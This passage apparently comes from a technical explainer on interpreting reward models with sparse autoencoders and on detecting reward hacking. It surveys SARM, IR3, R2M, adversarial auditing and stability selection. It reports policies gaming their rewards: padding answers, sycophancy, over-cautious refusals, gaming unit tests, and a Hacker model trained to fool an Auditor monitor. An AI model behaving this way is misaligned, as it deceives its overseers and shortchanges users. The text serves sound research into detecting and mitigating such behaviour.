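Suppose an answer activates three features with strengths 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and their weights are 0.6, −0.4 and 1.0. The features contribute 1.2, −0.6 and 0.5 points, for a total of 1.1. If the answer scores 1.4 points above the constant $c$, the features in the dictionary leave 0.3 points unexplained.

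A dictionary can reconstruct $h$ well and still miss much of what determines the score. If the direction $v$ accounts for only 5% of the variance in $h$, the dictionary could reproduce the other 95% and lose every difference in score.

Averaged over answers, feature $i$ contributes $w_i$ times its drift, so an analyst can compute shares and an effective number without first listing the features, but both depend on the dictionary. Sparsity within each answer doesn't imply concentration across answers. If each answer gets its extra reward from one feature, but the answers are spread evenly over 100 features, the effective number for the policy is 100.

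### Large effects and an unexplained remainder

The split is exact only at the last layer. For a dictionary trained on an earlier layer, the analyst has to remove a feature, run the rest of the network and see how the score changes. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an online research post from 2024 or earlier, did this for a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model). It used dictionaries of about 32,000 features for each of six layers.

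Removing 32,000 features one at a time is expensive, so the study first used attribution patching, which approximates the effect of removing feature $i$ by

$$f_i\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial f_i}$$

A single backward pass gives this estimate for every feature. Averaging the gradient over four points between a feature's full strength and zero made the estimate more accurate. The study then actually removed each of the 300 most important features, which took about a hundredth of the computation needed to test every feature.

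Some features had large effects. One responded to the phrase "I don't know", and removing that phrase from one answer raised its score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features responded to an exchange of thanks, and adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score considerably. The model also gave much higher scores to answers in which the assistant said it had been wrong and the user right.

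Removing the features seldom closed the whole gap. For repetitive answers, a difference remained after the main feature was removed, and a search found a second feature that responded to punctuation after repeated text. The directions of the two features had a cosine similarity of 0.14, roughly nine times what is typical for two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. Removing both closed most of the gap. For web addresses, which the model scored very low, removing the top five features was still not enough to close the gap. The dictionary had split one penalty into separate features for "https", slashes, dots and "com".

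The remainder could come from further fragments of the same feature, from errors in the dictionary, or from other differences between the answers being compared, such as missing punctuation. The study doesn't show how much each contributes. It also covered only the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score differences, out of about 155,000, so it would have missed features that matter a little in many answers.

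A reader of the post counted the pairs in the training data in which only one answer contained "https://". That answer was preferred 199 times and rejected 940 times, so a reward model that always favoured the answer without it would have been right in 83% of those cases. "I don't know" was a much weaker cue, with counts of 165 and 230. Another reader asked whether anyone needs a dictionary to find such cues, since developers already look through high-scoring answers, guess what they share and test the guess by editing. The post does not include this manual method as a baseline. The reply was that a dictionary also shows which other rewarded features an edit changes by accident, which a developer working by eye could easily miss.

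### A reward model built on dictionary features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid the remainder by putting the dictionary inside the reward model. Their design, SARM, starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model. They use only the activations at the last token of each text, where they expect the model to represent the whole text. The dictionary has 16 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, or 65,536 features for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, of which 192 can be active at once.

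They then discard every layer above the dictionary, freeze the encoder, and train the remaining layers and one weight per feature on ordinary preference data. The score is exactly the weighted sum of the features, $\sum_i w_i f_i$.

This did not make the reward model less accurate. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the largest version scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model from the Skywork family. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised one lowered the score to 68.4. The trained features therefore help, but a model can score fairly well using features that have no particular meaning, so accuracy is weak evidence that the labels describe the features correctly.

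The labels also need checking. A language model described one positively weighted feature as "ethical considerations", but the texts that activate it include a stock closing line inviting further questions as well as advice about sensitive information. A policy could raise its score through that feature by ending every answer with such a line. Training also changes the layers below the frozen encoder, so a feature may later respond to different things than it did when the dictionary was made.

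Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the weights gives useful control. They found the feature most closely associated with safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else. However, they tested only fixed answers, not a policy optimised against the edited score.

### IR3 step by step

Developers don't always have the reward model that shaped a policy. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct it from the policy's behaviour, then look for the features behind known failures. Their method needs only samples from the policy before and after optimisation.

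The first step recovers a reward. For each prompt, they take one answer from the optimised policy and four from the reference policy, and train a network to pick out the optimised one. The probability that answer $i$ is the optimised one is proportional to $\pi(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$. If the policy is the KL-penalised optimum, this ratio equals $e^{\lambda r(x,y_i)}/Z(x)$. All five answers share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels:

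$$P(i \text{ is the optimised answer}) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r(x,y_j)}}$$

A network that predicts these probabilities has therefore learned $\lambda r$, up to a constant for each prompt. For example, an answer that scores 2 points above each of the other four has a 65% chance of being the optimised one.

Real training stops short of the optimum and tends to amplify common habits before rare ones, so the recovered reward will give too much weight to common habits and too little to rare ones. It describes what the policy has learned, which is useful for studying concentration but can differ from what the reward model scores highly.

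To test this step, Beigi and colleagues optimised 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies against five known reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained new policies on the recovered rewards, and GPT-4 chose these policies' answers over the original policies' answers 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. The method needs a lot of samples. With 5,000 comparisons instead of 50,000, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

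The second step is to train a sparse autoencoder on the recovered reward network's last activations. The training loss includes the squared error in both the activations and the score, to keep the dictionary from missing the direction that determines the score.

The third step needs a set of answers already known to exploit the reward. For each feature, Beigi and colleagues average its contribution $w_i f_i$ over these exploiting answers. They subtract its average contribution over ordinary answers, then divide by the standard deviation of its contribution over those ordinary answers. They flag the feature if the result is above 2 and its average contribution over the exploiting answers is positive. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps features that are important everywhere, such as helpfulness, from being flagged just because their contributions are large.

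This threshold can miss common habits. Suppose a feature adds a fixed amount to the reward whenever it is present, and it is present in a share $p$ of ordinary answers. Even if every hacked answer has it, the index is only

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which exceeds 2 only if $p$ is below 20%. A habit found in 30% of ordinary answers can reach 1.53 at most, and ordinary gradient training tends to raise such habits early. Chance is not a good reason for setting the threshold so high. The average of 100 random ordinary answers has a standard error of only 0.1 on this scale, so it would rarely reach 0.5.

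The hacked examples can also differ from ordinary answers for reasons unrelated to hacking. If most of them answer medical questions, the comparison will also flag features that respond to medicine. Comparing each hacked answer with an ordinary answer to the same prompt would reduce this problem.

The procedure flagged 22 features for policies that exploited length. Beigi and colleagues sorted them into four families: verbose elaboration (8 features), redundant restatement (6), unnecessary caveats (5) and list-like padding (3). If all 22 contributed equally, the effective number of features would be 22 when counted individually, 3.6 when grouped by family, and 1 if a developer regarded all four families as ways of making an answer longer.

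### How well the flagged features detect hacking

The flagged features' combined contribution to an answer's score can serve as a detector. The table gives its AUROC, here the chance that a random hacked answer gets a higher value than a random normal one, for three kinds of hacking. It also gives the AUROC of the learned reward alone and of a simple rule chosen for each case, such as counting length:

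| Kind of hacking | Learned reward | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Over-cautious refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The advantage is smallest for length, where a simple rule already does fairly well. The abstract also claims a precision above 90%, but the results include no table for it and no false-alarm rate.

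A detector with an AUROC of 0.88 can still raise many false alarms. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spread for hacked and normal answers, catching 90% of hacked answers would also flag about 35% of normal ones. At a threshold that flags only 5% of normal answers, it would catch about half of the hacked ones. If one answer in 20 were hacked, about two-thirds of the answers flagged at that threshold would be normal.

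IR3's larger limitation is that it needs hacked examples. Beigi and colleagues say that 100 to 500 are enough, but someone has to recognise the failure before collecting them. IR3 can therefore identify unlisted features only for kinds of failure that people have already noticed.

### Signals that name no feature

Other methods try to detect that something has gone wrong without identifying what. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) averaged the policy's last-layer activations over each answer. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted answers by hand into eight that exploited the reward and eight that didn't. The average similarity between activations was 0.67 for two exploitative answers, 0.75 for two normal ones, and 0.45 for an exploitative answer and a normal one.

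So the exploitative and normal answers occupy different regions of the policy's activation space. The exploitative answers were no more alike than the normal ones, which fits the earlier point that concentration on a feature need not make answers uniform. But average similarities don't show how much the two groups overlap, and Huang and colleagues report neither a detection threshold nor a false-alarm rate. They also found that the same text produces different activations at different training steps, so a detector would need fresh normal examples at every checkpoint.

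To improve the reward model, R2M feeds it the policy's activations and updates the reward model's final layers during training. With GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 29.5% to 35.6%, while the average answer became slightly shorter. In a similar run with random noise in place of the activations, the win rate fell below that of ordinary training. The activations therefore carry useful information, though the experiment doesn't show which features that information concerns.

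A classifier can learn to distinguish genuine answers from reward hacking using examples that another model generates. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), one language model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small network, the Auditor, uses the reward model's last activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. The Hacker is also rewarded for fooling the Auditor, so both have to keep adapting.

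Not every high-scoring Hacker answer is an exploit, so the method has to choose which ones to use as bad examples. Let $C$ be the cosine between two directions in the reward model's activations, from the rejected answer to the preferred one and from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. Let $G$ be how far the Hacker's score exceeds the preferred answer's, as a multiple of the score gap between preferred and rejected. The filter ranks answers by

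$$S = (1-C)\,G$$

If the rejected, preferred and Hacker answers score 1, 2 and 4, then $G=2$. A Hacker answer with $C=0.2$ gets $S=1.6$ and looks like an exploit, while one with $C=0.9$ gets only $S=0.2$.

The filter relies on real improvement following the direction of human preference, so the hardest exploits for it to find are those that match the bias in the training data. In the earlier example of gradient starvation, preferred answers were 4 units longer and had 1 more unit of facts. If the activations recorded just those two features, an answer that added only length would have $C=0.97$, and the filter would hardly ever choose it as a bad example.

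After this contest, ordinary training multiplies each reward by the Auditor's estimate, raised to a chosen power. This works as intended only for positive rewards. Multiplying a reward of −4 by 0.1 raises it to −0.4, so the answer benefits from looking exploitative. The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, so developers have to set it before using such a multiplier.

After PPO training, Llama-3.1-8B gave sycophantic answers 67.6% of the time without the Auditor and 36.4% with it, close to the 34.1% before optimisation. The Auditor also reduced average length from 341 tokens to 157, and the rate of gaming unit tests in a coding task from 56.9% to 18.4%. Helpfulness was 78.6 with the Auditor and 79.2 without, which suggests that it didn't suppress many good answers. Beigi and colleagues also report that an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit helped suppress other kinds. The method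 needs no list of features or hand-collected exploits, but it needs preference data, independent checks on the good examples and a second policy trained to cheat.

An older indicator, the Cluster Separation Index, comes from InfoRM, a reward model that Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024. InfoRM compresses each answer into a small representation, and its training penalises information that doesn't help predict preferences. The index groups the optimised policy's answers in that compressed space and rises when large groups lie far from the reference policy's answers. It doesn't require hacked examples, but the reward model must be trained with this compression. Because the index measures only distance, a policy that learned a much better way of answering could also raise it. As a defence, InfoRM reduced sycophancy to 43.7% in Beigi and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B test, a smaller reduction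 than the Auditor achieved.

### When the method makes the list short

Tools that do name features inherit the problems of sparse selection, including choices between correlated features that change from sample to sample.

Suppose the learned reward is length plus number of headings, each scaled to variance one, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The best fit using only one of them has a weight of 1.9 and explains 95% of the variance in the reward. A sparse method will probably stop there and report an effective number of features of 1, although the reward depends equally on both. It is equally likely to select either feature, so a new sample has a 50% chance of changing the selection.

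The problem remains when only one of the two features matters. Suppose the reward depends on length but not on headings, and other attributes account for most of its variation. Suppose also that length correlates with the reward at 0.30 and headings at 0.27. In a sample of 100 answers, headings will have the higher correlation about 24% of the time. With 1,000 answers, this falls to about 1%.

A dictionary can hide features in the same way. If two habits nearly always occur together, a sparse autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by representing both with a single direction. It can also split one habit into several features, as happened with web addresses. The length of the list therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary and the number of features allowed to be active. Analysts should repeat the analysis with other settings and random seeds before treating a short list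 as evidence of concentration.

### Testing the selected features

Stability selection is a way to find out whether a selected feature depends on accidents of the sample. The analyst draws many random halves of the data, runs the selection on each, and keeps only features that it picks in, say, at least 90% of the halves. Meinshausen and Bühlmann, who introduced the method in 2010, proved a limit on false selections. If each run picks $q$ of $p$ candidates and the required share is $\tau$, the expected number of irrelevant features that pass is at most

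$$\frac{q^2}{(2\tau-1)\,p}$$

Picking 50 of 10,000 candidates with a required share of 90% gives a limit of 0.31. The proof assumes that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be picked and that the method does at least as well as guessing. Proxy features break the first assumption because they correlate with relevant ones. In the earlier example of polish, accuracy and clarity, one-step selection with plenty of data would choose polish in almost every half, so polish would be stable even though it is spurious.

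Selection can also be arbitrary when two features are tied, as length and headings are in the example. With large samples, a rule that requires a feature to win in 90% of the halves will certify one of the two and drop the other in 20% of datasets. The halves all come from the same dataset and share its chance patterns, so the share of halves in which length wins isn't always close to 50%. It is equally likely to be any number from 0% to 100%. Grouping strongly correlated features first, and counting a selection of either as a selection of the group, avoids this arbitrary choice.

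An analyst who searches 32,000 irrelevant features for the one that best matches the score in 1,000 answers will find a correlation of about 0.13 by chance. Selecting features on some prompts and measuring their fit on others removes that correlation. But the analyst still can't tell length from headings this way, because either one would also explain 95% of the variance in new answers.

Causal tests can separate the effects of headings and length. A fit that uses only headings predicts that one more unit of headings raises the score by 1.9 points, but adding that unit without changing the length raises it by only 1 point.

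Analysts can also intervene on the activations, by ablation (setting a feature's strength to zero) or by steering (adding its direction). At the last layer, the formula already gives the effect of either intervention. For example, ablating feature $i$ lowers the score by exactly $w_i f_i$. In an earlier layer, the effect depends on how the rest of the network responds, so intervening there provides new information. Removing correlated features together matters here too, since one can make up for the loss of another, as the two features for repeated text did.

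An analyst can misunderstand a feature even when it has a large effect on the score. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes features that appeared to respond to film titles and famous names. These features affected the score, but attempts to exploit them by editing prompts failed. The paper suggests that they actually responded to items in a list, but doesn't test this.

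None of these tests shows whether a policy relies on the feature, but developers can find out by changing the reward and training again. Beigi and colleagues continued training a policy on the recovered reward with the flagged features removed, which reduced the gap between the learned and true rewards from 1.86 to 0.62. Penalising the flagged features reduced it to 0.41. InfoRM, the best existing method they tried, left a gap of 1.08. This is fairly strong evidence that the flagged features mattered, but the comparison has no run that removed the same number of randomly chosen features, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra training or a generally weaker reward.
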